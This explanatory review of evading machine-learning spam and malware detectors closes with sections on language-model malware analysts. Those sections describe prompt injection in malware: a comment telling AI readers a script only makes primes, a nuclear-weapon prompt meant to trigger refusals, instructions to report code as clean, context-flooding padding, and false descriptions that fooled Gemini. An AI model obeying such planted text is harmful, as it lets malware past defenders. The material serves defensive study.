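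However, one of those measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, limits how much the attack can have achieved. It is the largest gap, at any score, between the shares of altered and unaltered files below that score. For the basic attack it was 0.018, so whatever threshold the classifier used, the changes can have got at most 1.8 percentage points more of the malware past it. The attack was hard to notice because it changed so few verdicts. Acharya and Zhang report that larger changes evaded the classifier more often and also left a stronger signal.

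That trade-off would be less useful to a real defender, because the comparison used two batches of only malware, and a company doesn't have its incoming malware sorted into such a batch. If an attacker sends 100 altered files among a million others, they will barely affect the overall distribution of scores, even if they all get through.

### Can drift and evasion be told apart?

Pendlebury and colleagues describe evasion as an artificial worst case of drift. Both appear in the data as files that differ from the training set, and the reason for the change can't be inferred from a score or a distance. A new malware family can look very unusual even if its author never thought about learned detectors, while a file carefully altered to evade detection can look ordinary.

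Other evidence can help distinguish ordinary drift from evasion. If a new version of Android is responsible, harmless apps should change as well. If someone is evading the detector, the changes should appear mainly in malicious files and lower their scores, perhaps soon after a detector update. A company could also keep a second, equally accurate detector that it never releases, and run both on the same files. Ordinary drift should reduce their accuracy about equally, while attackers who test their files against the released detector should reduce its accuracy more. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out evasion, because changes that fool one model often fool another trained on similar data, as the attacks on Magika showed.

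The cause may not matter for the next update, since an expert gives the file the same label either way, but it does matter for deciding what to do if the update fails. More labels may be enough to catch up with a new family. If an attacker can easily keep making the same kind of change, however, the defender has a reason to change the features instead.

### Attacks with no earlier sample

Retraining needs at least one labelled example of an attack, or of something similar. In the 48-hour spam campaign, the filter misses the first messages but can be retrained on them to catch the rest. If a criminal writes a program for one company and uses it once, there is no example until the attack is over, so even retraining every minute would make no difference.

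The existing detector may still recognise such a file because it resembles other malware. Miller and colleagues found 6,873 malicious files that every antivirus engine in their study had missed when first scanned. With 80 reviews a day, their detector caught 44% of them at a false positive rate of 1%, and 32% at a rate of 0.1%. It did better than the engines but still missed most of the files. Few of these files were probably written for a single victim by someone who had studied the detector.

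A missed file of this kind can also make the next version of the classifier worse. In Miller's system, a file that no antivirus engine flags and no reviewer examines enters the training set labeled "harmless".

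## Using what is known of attackers' aims and costs

Defenders can retrain a detector on an attack only after they have examples of it, but they know some things about attackers beforehand. Most spammers want to make money, so they have little reason to use an expensive method when a cheap one works. They also need somewhere to send mail from and a way to collect payment. Defenders can target these needs, often without changing the detector.

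### How attackers outside the laboratory evade detectors

The attackers in most of the experiments so far were researchers, and many of them calculated which changes would lower a detector's score. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that criminals do the same. White-box attackers calculate gradients from a neural network's weights to find the most effective change.

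They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The search returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because many victims would not recognise an attack or report it publicly.

A security company then gave them records from its commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website. The detector uses several image classifiers to check logos, login forms and the page's overall appearance. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and was unsure about 9,174 of them, which it passed to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that someone might have altered to evade the detector:

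| Change to the page | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Some pages combined several changes. Many of the changes interfere with software that reads text in images, as the distorted pictures in image spam did in 2007. None requires knowledge of the detector's weights. The other 4,500 or so pages didn't look like evasion. They differed from the training data for reasons such as a company's new logo, so this kind of drift created far more work for the analysts than evasion did.

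Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't be certain how anyone made the 100 pages. In slides presenting the paper, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." They were also likely to miss the most successful attacks of the kind they were looking for, because they chose the pages from those the detector was uncertain about. An attacker who optimises a page against a detector tries to get it classified as harmless with high confidence, and a page that achieved this would not have been in the sample.

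In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of real sites. They used a much larger collection of 451,514 phishing pages imitating 270 brands, gathered from addresses reported to an industry group between July 2021 and July 2023. The detectors performed 20.7% worse than on the tidier datasets in earlier research. One caught 78% of the phishing pages but also flagged 93% of harmless ones.

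Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 of the failures by hand. Some phishing pages exploited the way a detector works, for instance by leaving out the login form it looks for. Others imitated the logos and layouts of harmless sites, or made simple changes such as altering a logo's colour. One fake Facebook page showed the company's name in capitals and a different typeface. But a criminal who leaves out a logo may just be careless, so a missed page doesn't prove that its maker was trying to evade a detector. Some failures also came from out-of-date lists of companies' logos, which defenders can correct without considering attackers.

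Other criminals pay someone else to do the evasion. Google's Bursztein described rapid growth, in the years before 2018, in underground services that helped criminals produce "fully undetectable" files. Some tested a customer's file against all the antivirus programs. Others automatically repackaged malicious documents to hide their contents, and offered a warranty that the result would go undetected. In effect, these services sell black-box attacks, because a customer who knows nothing about machine learning can keep changing a file until no program detects it.

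An attacker may be sophisticated without using gradients. In *Facebook Immune System*, Stein, Chen and Mangla describe the attackers Facebook faced as well funded, with full-time skilled workers and networks of infected computers. Nasr and colleagues used gradients in their attack on Gmail's file-type model, but they assume that an attacker without gradients would run a similar search by trying random changes and keeping the best. That search would take more attempts but would still produce altered files that the model misclassifies.

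All this evidence comes from attacks that somebody noticed. In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months. Every message had passed all of the companies' security layers before a recipient recognised it as phishing, so the study would not include messages that fooled their recipients too. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) found that people who said they visited a brand's website more often were worse at telling real pages from phishing ones, probably because they were overconfident.

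Defenders can limit this uncertainty by having experts check a random sample of the detector's verdicts, as *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) recommends. If experts check 3,000 randomly chosen delivered messages and find no evasions, defenders can be about 95% confident that evasions make up less than 0.1% of delivered mail. For a service that delivers 10 million messages a day, that could still mean up to 10,000 evasions a day.

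### Judging the sender instead of the message

Spammers can easily rewrite a message, but changing where it comes from is harder. The original design of email let anyone put any address in the "From" line. Engineers later added authentication, which lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. Those servers can also add a digital signature to each message, and the owner can ask other mail services to reject messages that fail these checks.

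Authentication works against phishers who want to use a bank's real address, whatever their messages say. It also makes it harder to flood a victim with bounced mail by forging their address. The engineers worked out that both kinds of attacker needed to forge addresses, and they made that harder without having to change the spam classifier.

But authentication only shows which domain sent a message. Spammers can register a domain and sign everything they send from it, so mail services also score each sender's reputation. If users and filters have judged 40,000 of a domain's 50,000 messages to be spam, the service can treat the next one with suspicion even if every word in it is new. If the spammer moves to a new domain, the service can limit how much mail it accepts from that domain until the domain has a record. Spammers then have to keep replacing their domains or find a way to use another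 sender's good reputation.

Taylor and colleagues saw spammers move to free email accounts with good reputations. Bursztein describes a good-word attack in which a spammer exploited a quirk in how Gmail displayed attachments. The spammer added a part that recipients couldn't see and filled it with the names of reputable domains.

People who build sender reputation systems model the attacker when they decide that a sender's history is harder to change than a message's text. The score itself can be a simple running count that uses no information about spammers' aims. It depends on labels, so false "not spam" reports can corrupt it. According to Bursztein, Gmail combines its reputation system with a large linear classifier, a neural network and other methods so that an attacker has to get past all of them at once.

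Facebook goes further and leaves content until last. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked for its parent company Meta, describe four layers of defence against spam:

- The automation layer checks whether a program, instead of a person, is carrying out an action.
- The access layer looks for fake or stolen accounts.
- The activity layer looks for unusual behaviour, such as an account that does things too quickly or contacts people in an unusual pattern.
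- The application layer examines the content itself, for instance for nudity or hate speech.

Most research on evading spam filters considers attacks on something like the application layer alone. The activity layer relies on spammers having to act differently from ordinary users to reach their goal. Someone who wants to advertise to a million strangers can rewrite the advertisement but still has to contact them all. The layers also share information. If an account looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to block, Facebook can lower the number of actions it allows that account. Apruzzese and colleagues describe what an attacker has to overcome but give no figures for how much spam gets through.

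Behaviour can also reveal an attack that nobody predicted. When the price of bitcoin passed $10,000 in late 2017, Google saw a surge of people trying to use its cloud computers to create bitcoin without paying, for instance with stolen credit cards. Bursztein says that Google couldn't have anticipated how large the problem would become. But a computer creating bitcoin uses its resources very differently from normal, and Google's existing system for spotting unusual activity detected this. He adds that new attacks often appear when a company launches a product or when an old form of abuse suddenly becomes more profitable. A defender who watches for these events can prepare before the first attack arrives.

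### Slowing down trial and error

An attacker who doesn't know a detector's weights usually has to learn from its responses. Bursztein recommends telling attackers as little as possible, delaying any feedback they do get, and limiting how many tests each account or internet address can make. These measures make testing slower and more expensive even if the detector stays the same.

An attacker can get around a limit on tests per account by buying more accounts, but a delay before each verdict is harder to avoid that way. EvadeML, the program that searched for malicious PDFs that could evade a classifier, tested up to 20 generations of 48 copies each, or 960 files. If a service allowed each account 10 tests a day, an attacker would need 96 days to test them all with one account, but only one day with 96 accounts. If every verdict instead took a day to arrive, the attacker could send all 48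 copies in a generation at once but would have to wait for the results before creating the next generation, so the search would take 20 days however many accounts the attacker had.

Facebook also makes its responses hard to interpret. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which of the four layers was responsible. The company may remove the post, ban the account, ask for proof that the user is human, or do nothing for a while, and it may respond differently to the same post at different times. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that Facebook's automation layer also stops attackers from running many tests in a short period.

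Raff and colleagues describe how researchers trained a copy of the spam filter made by Proofpoint, an email security company, using information that its product had placed in emails. The researchers then used the copy to develop messages that also fooled the original. A company can stop this kind of leak by removing the information, without retraining the filter.

Limits on testing may just make attackers rely more on skill. In the phishing part of the 2021 evasion contest, four teams got all ten of their pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team that used the fewest won. It had two members and finished on day 42, after making detailed changes that required expert knowledge of how web pages work. The contestant who used 608 queries worked alone and finished on day 12. The team that used 9,982 had probably automated most of its work.

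Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries alone can make an attack look like less work than it was. The submission dates don't measure the work either, because the winners waited to see how others did and submitted nothing until day 31. Still, the contest shows that some people can succeed with fewer than five queries per page and detector, which is too few for an ordinary query limit to stop.

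Limits also do little to protect antivirus software that customers install on their own computers, because an attacker can buy a copy and test files on it, as the testing services do. Limits don't stop an attacker who practises on stand-in models either, the method that worked against Kaspersky's network and Google's Magika. They help most when the detector runs on the company's own servers and the attacker needs an account to reach it.

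### Going after the money

Filters raise the cost of reaching each customer, and how much this matters depends on what the spam earns. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured these earnings by infiltrating Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam. They changed the links in some of its pharmacy advertisements to lead to a harmless copy of the shop, which recorded attempts to buy but took no money.

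In 26 days, the computers sent almost 350 million of these emails. Recipients' mail servers accepted about 83 million of them, about 10,500 people visited the shop, and 28 tried to buy something, or about one for every 12 million emails sent. The orders averaged just under $100 and came to about $2,700, or about $8 per million emails.

At the time, sending spam through someone else's network reportedly cost a little under $80 per million emails, about ten times what these emails earned. Kanich and colleagues therefore thought Storm's operators were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves. The researchers estimated they had altered only about 1.5% of the network's mail, which would put the whole campaign's sales at about $7,000 a day. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 28 sales.

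When profits are this thin, a filter can put spammers out of business without catching every message. If better filtering halves the number of people who see an advertisement, it also roughly halves sales, while the cost of sending stays the same. However, a spammer who owns a network of infected computers can send twice as many emails for little extra money. This may be one reason spam volumes kept rising while the amount reaching inboxes stayed about the same.

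Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for something spammers could not replace so easily. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months and traced what sellers of medicines, imitation luxury goods and software needed to make a sale, including domain names, web hosting and a way to take card payments. They identified the banks that handled the payments by placing more than 100 test orders.

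"Click Trajectories" (2011) reports that three banks handled the payments for about 95% of the goods advertised in the spam studied. A seller could replace a blocked domain quickly and cheaply, but opening an account with a new bank took longer and cost more. Blocking these payments would therefore hurt sellers more than blocking their websites, and it would affect every email advertising their goods, regardless of its wording.

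*Priceless* (2012), by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, followed companies' efforts over two years to get sellers' bank accounts closed. Brand owners made test purchases to find out which bank a seller used, then complained to card networks such as Visa. The networks pressed the banks, which closed sellers' accounts. Some sellers lost the ability to take card payments or shut down. Others moved to new banks and started screening customers to keep out test buyers.

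The sellers adapted to this, just as spammers had adapted to filters, but adapting was more expensive. Each new bank account took time and money, and sellers who turned away suspicious orders also lost real ones. Researchers and investigators modelled the sellers' business by tracing payments, and banks and card networks took the action, so no spam filter had to change. The method works only on criminals who need a bank to take card payments, which excludes those who steal passwords or demand a ransom in cryptocurrency.

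### Treating detection as a game

Some researchers model attackers' likely reactions as a mathematical game, as Dalvi and colleagues did for spam in 2004. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) does this for Windows malware. Its game is almost the same as the adversarial training loop described earlier, with a program that modifies malware as the attacker. The attacker is assumed to know the current detector, to choose from a fixed set of changes that keep the malware working, and to care only about evading detection. The game leaves out what a change costs the attacker, what an infection is worth and when the attacker would give up. It therefore describes attackers' motives less fully than Dalvi's game, which included both costs and profits.

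Jurečková and colleagues compared ordinary training, a single round of retraining on evasive files, and the repeated game. This table shows the share of malicious files that evaded each detector:

| Malware family | Ordinary training | One round of retraining | Repeated game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

One round was clearly not enough for two of the three families. But the experiment used only 250 malicious and 250 harmless files per family, and judging by the percentages, each test contained about 50 malicious files. For Strab, 1.9% would be one file out of 53. The paper also reports that the average number of queries needed to evade the Strab detector rose from 31 to 3,118, but the 3,118 would be based on that one file.

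Jurečková and colleagues also used the same attacking program in training and testing. They say the two sides reached a practical equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by changing its strategy. This is true at most for that program, because an attacker with a different method could still do better.

Jurečková and colleagues do not report using their method in a real product. Google and Facebook describe defending their services with layers, reputation scores and limits on testing, and neither mentions solving a game. One likely reason is that a realistic game requires figures for what attackers earn and spend, and Kanich's team had to infiltrate a criminal network to get even a rough estimate. As in other adversarial training, Jurečková's team used their model of the attacker only in training, and the detector had to change.

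### When is it worth making the classifier itself harder to evade?

Many of these measures leave the classifier as it was, which raises the question of whether companies should pay for adversarial training at all. Raff and colleagues argue that most should not. They compare an ordinary classifier with a robust one, meaning one trained to resist evasion. Write *A* for the ordinary classifier's accuracy, *z* for the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* for the share of all items that are deliberate attacks on the classifier. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary classifier, while the robust one handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. The expected error rates are then

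ordinary: (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p*

robust: 1 − *A* + *z*

If all errors are equally serious, the two classifiers are equally good when *z* = *pA*. For example, if the ordinary classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of items are attacks, the robust one is worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%.

Training costs make robustness less attractive. Raff and colleagues say that training a robust model can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. If this adds *D* to the cost of checking each item, and an error costs *c* on average, the robust version pays for itself only if *c*(*pA* − *z*) is greater than *D*. If making the classifier in the example robust lowers its accuracy by half a percentage point and adds one cent per item, the average error would have to cost more than $2.22 for the robust version to pay for itself.

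If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the company in the example could accept a loss of up to 8.7 percentage points of accuracy instead of 0.95. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the two costs may differ by orders of magnitude. Their calculation therefore helps a company organise the decision, but it can't settle the matter unless the company knows how often it is attacked and how much each attack costs.

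Raff and colleagues recommend trying cheaper protections first. A company can require a credit card before someone may use its classifier, add handwritten rules, or retrain regularly so that an attack soon goes out of date. To protect training data, it can add a digital signature to each example and its label, which would reveal any later tampering. An attacker may have easier options than fooling the classifier. Raff and colleagues note that criminals can already hide malware from antivirus programs with widely available packing software, which compresses or encrypts files.

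Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar case in an online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He argued that the hard part of an attack is building a tool that can produce many different malicious files without leaving a recognisable mark on them, rather than finding the best disguise. He bet that if criminals used most of the published attacks on a large scale, Sophos would block them within hours and force the criminals to rewrite their tool. This was a prediction rather than a test result, but it fits with the unusual section names that Anderson's software left in the files it altered.

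Battista Biggio, who studies evasion, replied that such attacks still show that a model has not learned what people expect. Apruzzese and colleagues think both men had a point because they were talking about different attackers. Sophos worries mostly about attacks on many customers at once, which soon provide examples to learn from. Much of the research concerns subtle attacks that might never be noticed, but it has often ignored costs. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 27% did not mention costs, and only three gave an amount of money.

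There are several good replies to Raff and colleagues. Making a classifier robust doesn't always make it much less accurate. After the commercial antivirus network was trained on permitted edits to its sandbox reports, it was as accurate on unaltered programs as it had been before. Some of the easier protections are also too weak to support the argument. Retraining Magika with a new random seed, for example, gave it little protection, and signing examples and labels would not have stopped the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, in which every label was correct. Spammers have also repeatedly tried to poison Gmail's filter, though Raff and colleagues put the chance of a poisoning attack at close to zero.

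A more basic difficulty is that *p* can change, because attackers choose their methods partly according to what works. A company that improves all its other defences gives them a reason to attack the classifier. Raff and colleagues accept this, and expect attacks on the classifier to become the easiest option eventually if companies improve only their other security. They say robustness should be part of companies' long-term plans.

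Their own examples include two cases in which the classifier had to change. They call robust machine learning one of the few workable answers to the Cylance bypass, because anyone could buy the product and study it at home. Google also had to protect Gmail's file-type model by training a new version on scrambled input, although it did not use adversarial training.

Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for governments, for organisations whose defences are especially profitable to break, and for companies that supply models to many others. An antivirus company ships the same model to millions of computers, and a large mail service protects accounts that criminals are eager to reach. Advice that suits most businesses may therefore be wrong for those that build spam filters and malware detectors.

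## Adding language models to malware analysis

An analyst who isn't sure about a file reads its code or runs it in a sandbox to try to work out what the program is for. Most learned detectors can't do this. Companies and researchers have begun to give some of the analyst's reading to large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and program code.

A language model can read a program's code, or a report of what the program did in a sandbox, and explain what the program seems to be for. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how general knowledge might help. In one collection of sandbox reports, the word "Spotify" appeared in 3% of the samples, all of them malware. An ordinary classifier would learn to treat the word as a sign of malware, but a language model should recognize it as the name of a music service and ignore it.

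### How Project Ire reads a program

Microsoft announced an automatic malware analyst called Project Ire in August 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the time. It gets a file with no information about where the file came from. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes roughly these steps:

1. Ordinary analysis tools identify the file's type and structure and pick out parts that deserve attention.
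2. Other tools work out the order in which the parts of the program can run. Decompilers turn its machine code into something closer to the code a programmer wrote.
3. The language model examines the program one function (a self-contained block of code) at a time, and calls on more tools when it needs them.
4. The system logs each finding together with the evidence for it.
5. A checking tool compares the claims in the model's report with the log.
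6. The system classifies the file as malicious or harmless.

In one case, the checking tool flagged as unsupported the model's claim that a piece of code was meant to hinder analysts. This kind of check can catch claims that go beyond the evidence, but it can't show that the model has examined the relevant evidence.

Microsoft published results from two tests. Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the system flags:

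| Test files | Precision | Recall | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections of Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files waiting for expert review | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

The driver test was probably easier. Its malicious files came from a public database of drivers that attackers had used, and its harmless files came from Windows Update, so the two groups may have differed in ways that had nothing to do with whether they were malicious. The second test used files that none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify, all created after the language models' training data ended.

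The second set of figures implies that a little over half of those files were malicious. Project Ire would then have flagged about 650 files, about 70 of them harmless, and missed roughly 1,600 malicious ones. That could still save experts a lot of work, since every file was already in their queue. But if the system scanned 100,000 ordinary files, 1% of them malicious, it would flag 260 malicious files and 3,960 harmless ones at the same error rates.

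Microsoft also says Project Ire was the first analyst at the company, human or machine, to make a strong enough case against one piece of malware from an advanced hacking group for it to be blocked automatically. Microsoft's *Project Ire* page says the system "will ship as Binary Analyzer" inside the company's Defender organisation, but gives no results from regular use.

### Writing rules from behaviour reports

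Trident uses a language model mainly to write detection rules. Saul and colleagues first tried a simpler approach, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro to classify programs directly from their sandbox reports. On 500 malicious and 500 harmless programs from BODMAS, the timestamped collection of Windows files, it caught 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs, far too many for regular use.

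Gemini flagged one harmless program partly because it changed the computer's proxy settings, which affect how the computer connects to the internet. The researchers had the model turn this reason into a rule and ran it on 7,006 harmless programs, of which it matched 158 (2.3%). The single report the model was given didn't show how often harmless programs do the same thing.

The researchers therefore had the model write rules in advance and tested them on labelled files. It produced 13,998 rules from 4,307 malicious programs, and each rule described a suspicious behaviour. The researchers discarded every rule that didn't run properly or that matched a harmless program from the same month, which left 8,648. They then grouped rules that seemed to describe the same behaviour. The system labels a new program harmless if it matches no rule and malicious if it matches more than six groups. Gemini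 reads the reports on the rest.

The full Trident system adds a set of decision trees that judge a file without running it. The trees, the rules and Gemini each get a vote, though the system consults Gemini only when the other two disagree. Saul and colleagues prepared everything on files from September 2019 or earlier and tested it on the following twelve months:

| Detector | Malware caught | Harmless programs flagged |
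|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% |
| Rules, with Gemini deciding doubtful cases | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Decision trees, never retrained | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Decision trees, retrained every month | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% |

The averages don't show how much the decision trees worsened over the year. Without retraining, their F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91, while Trident's started and ended at 0.975. In the last two months, the trees missed about 15% of malware from families they had been trained on. The rules, with Gemini's help, missed between 3% and 7% of such malware throughout the year. They also missed less malware from new families than the trees did in 11 of the 12 months.

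Saul and colleagues attribute this to behaviour changing more slowly than a file's other properties. A program from a new family may hide itself or survive a restart the same way older malware does. But that can't fully explain it, because three ordinary classifiers trained on the same sandbox reports did get worse over the year. The language model's selection of what to look for seems to have helped too.

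That choice may have benefited from hindsight. Gemini's training data ran to January 2025, more than four years after the newest file in the test, while the decision trees were trained on nothing later than September 2019. Gemini could therefore draw on what people had written about later malware when it chose which behaviours to write rules about. The researchers checked for memorised files by writing new rules from 4,307 malicious programs first seen in 2026 and testing them on 589 others. The rules caught 93.9%, almost the same as before, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the high detection rate. However, the check provides little evidence about decay, because the new training and test files came from the same year, and it included no new harmless programs.

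Trident did slightly better than trees retrained every month on a random 1% of new files, and it needed no new labels during the year. The researchers didn't put the retrained trees into Trident, so the comparison doesn't show how much combining the two methods would help.

Most of the malware that the rules missed had very short sandbox reports. Some programs had crashed, and others had probably detected the sandbox and done nothing suspicious. The decision trees can still catch these files because they work without running them. But two of Trident's three votes depend on the sandbox report, so both can be wrong when malware does nothing suspicious in the sandbox, even if the decision trees are right.

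Running a program in a sandbox can also take five minutes or more. Saul and colleagues cite a Microsoft report that the company blocked 4.5 million new malicious files a day in 2025. At five minutes each, they would occupy about 15,600 sandboxes around the clock. Saul and colleagues expect companies to use methods that need fewer resources for the easy files first.

### Large files and verdicts that are hard to check

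Reading code avoids the need for a sandbox, but programs can be very large. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*, point out that a video game can exceed 40 gigabytes. ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million pictures for training image classifiers, takes up 17 gigabytes once the pictures have been shrunk. Few programs are as large as a game, but malware authors pad their files to make them harder to analyse.

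Most language models compare every piece of their input with every other piece. If the input becomes ten times as long, this step can need a hundred times as much memory. Cutting the input short saves memory but may remove the malicious part. Language models also tend to do best when related information is close together, but programs jump around as they run, so consecutive steps may be far apart in the file.

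Raff and colleagues, some of whom work for the security company CrowdStrike, cite a demonstration in which AI agents spent 46 minutes analysing one fairly small piece of malware with no serious defences. At that rate, one such system would analyse about 31 files a day. This may still be worthwhile, because a detailed analysis takes an experienced person hours to weeks. Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset*, an article about the paper, makes the same point for security teams that receive more alerts than they can clear.

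One way to save time is to read only part of each program. *TRIAGE-CPG* (Sava, Küchler and colleagues, 2026) used a simple formula to choose functions that looked important, such as those that contained a lot of code or called on services provided by Windows. A language model read those and could request up to 30 more. It then labelled the program harmless, malicious or suspicious (needing closer analysis). On average, the best model read about 40 of roughly 1,000 functions per program.

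Sava and colleagues tested eight models on 600 Windows programs, half of them malicious. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 65% of the malware, sent another 12% for closer analysis and cleared the remaining 23% as harmless. It also cleared 94% of the harmless programs. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the same instructions, cleared only about 3% of the malware but also only a third of the harmless programs. An operator who replaced one model with another could end up with a very different detector.

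At least ten antivirus engines had flagged each malicious file, and none had flagged any of the harmless ones. So the results don't show how the models would do on malware that other detectors miss, the kind of file in Project Ire's second test.

Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 78% of malware in the smallest fifth of the files but only 33% in the largest fifth. Letting a model choose more functions to read didn't solve this. In trials with a smaller model, the extra reading mostly cleared harmless programs that had initially looked suspicious, and rarely caught malware that the first selection had missed. If none of the functions a model reads first looks suspicious, it has nothing to guide its choice of what to read next. Packed files were also difficult, because packing hides the code the model needs to read.

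Raff and colleagues contrast malware analysis with programming, where people also use language models. A programmer can run tests to see whether new code works, but no similar test can settle whether a program is malicious, and even skilled analysts may disagree. Microsoft likewise says that Project Ire has to make judgement calls that only an expert can review.

The model's explanation gives a reviewer something to check, but it can mislead them. Sava and colleagues compared the models' reports on malware with information from VirusTotal and found that the listed capabilities agreed in 75% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. For harmless programs, on average, 35% of the reports claimed more than the evidence supported. Another language model made these comparisons, so the figures are uncertain. Raff and colleagues cite research in which people kept relying too much on automated advice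 even after training about its risks.

### Malware that language models rewrite

Attackers use language models to write and change malware, but there is little published evidence that this has made detection harder. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes PROMPTFLUX, a malicious script that uses Google's Gemini to rewrite the script's source code and then runs the new version. Google considered PROMPTFLUX experimental.

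Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found seven versions of one piece of malware built within six days. It takes this pace as a sign that the developer had help from a language model. A person could also work that fast without one, so the pace alone is weak evidence. The company says its products detected all seven versions.

The attacker's skill still seems to matter. Cisco Talos' *why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* draws on records of attackers' requests to AI systems and reports that novices use AI to put together malware full of bugs.

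Attackers were producing huge numbers of different files long before they had language models, often by packing the same program in different ways. A language model can rewrite the program itself, which could change features that survive repacking. Trident's rules should detect rewritten malware better than most detectors do if it still does the same things, but Saul and colleagues did not separately test malware that a model had rewritten.

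### Text written for the analyst's language model

Some malware authors have started to put messages in their files for the language models that might examine them. This is a form of prompt injection, which means placing text in data that a model reads so that the model takes it as an instruction. It can work because the analyst's question and the contents of the file both reach the model as text.

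*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) has some reason to assume such a reader. It points out that VirusTotal and Microsoft's Defender both offer AI-written explanations of suspicious files.

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), written for Cisco Talos, counted 84 samples from four malware families that contained text of this kind. The samples were collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, was a script that gave an attacker control of a computer. A comment at the top told AI systems that the script only generated prime numbers and that they didn't need to analyse it. At least four other attackers copied the comment word for word into their own scripts.

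In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That figure excludes the less successful techniques and doesn't measure attacks on real victims. Eighty-four samples in a year and a half is very few compared with the millions of malicious files that Microsoft blocks every day. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, so an attacker may think it worth doing even if it seldom works.

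In August 2026, the security company ESET reported a different approach, which it named GuardBreaker. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) traces it to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that was attacking targets in Ukraine. The group's malicious script, which was written to download and install more malware, contained a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon. According to ESET's *GuardBreaker*, the comment was meant to make a language model refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code.

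Nobody has shown that GuardBreaker worked. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reporting names no model or security product that the comment got past, and ESET itself describes an attempt. But models do sometimes refuse to analyse malware. When Saul and colleagues tested Gemini on 1,000 sandbox reports, the model gave no verdict on three malicious programs because it classed the content as prohibited. It never did this for a harmless program. Whether such a refusal lets malware through depends on how the surrounding software handles it.

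ESET also describes attacks hidden in packages, ready-made code that programmers download from public collections. One package contained an instruction for any model that read it to report the code as clean. Another repeated a phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would reach the limit of how much text it could read before it got to the malicious part.

Language models may resist direct commands more easily than plausible false explanations. Choi and colleagues tested 35 malicious Windows programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified. Adding commands to the files changed none of its verdicts, but adding a plausible false account of the program's purpose made it call 30 of them harmless. Two other models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, were harder to fool, but they became less confident and rated some of the malware as less serious.

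A false description of what a program does stands out less than a command addressed to an AI system. Scanners can search for such commands, which few harmless programs have any reason to contain, but harmless programs often include descriptions of what they do. This weakens Fetterman's reassuring argument that defenders can always detect text aimed at a language model because it must be readable.

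### Treating the text as evidence

Fetterman recommends that defenders keep using language models but build systems that treat text in a file as evidence, never as an instruction. The FRUITSHELL script contained no code for generating prime numbers, so a model that compared the comment with the code would find that the comment was false and have good reason to be suspicious. A comment addressed to AI systems can reveal malware, just as "che4p" can reveal spam.

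Telling a model to be careful isn't enough, however. ESET says current language models can't reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted content. When Choi and colleagues added instructions to verify the claims in a file, Gemini 2.5 Pro still called 15 of the 35 malicious programs harmless, half as many as before.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the system should separate facts it has verified from claims that the attacker could have written. For example, an attacker could write in a program's description that it comes from a well-known security company. Ordinary software can check whether the file carries that company's digital signature and give the model the result. Even a genuine signature doesn't prove that a file is safe. Unit 42 found malware disguised as a recipe app and signed with a real certificate, which the issuer later revoked.

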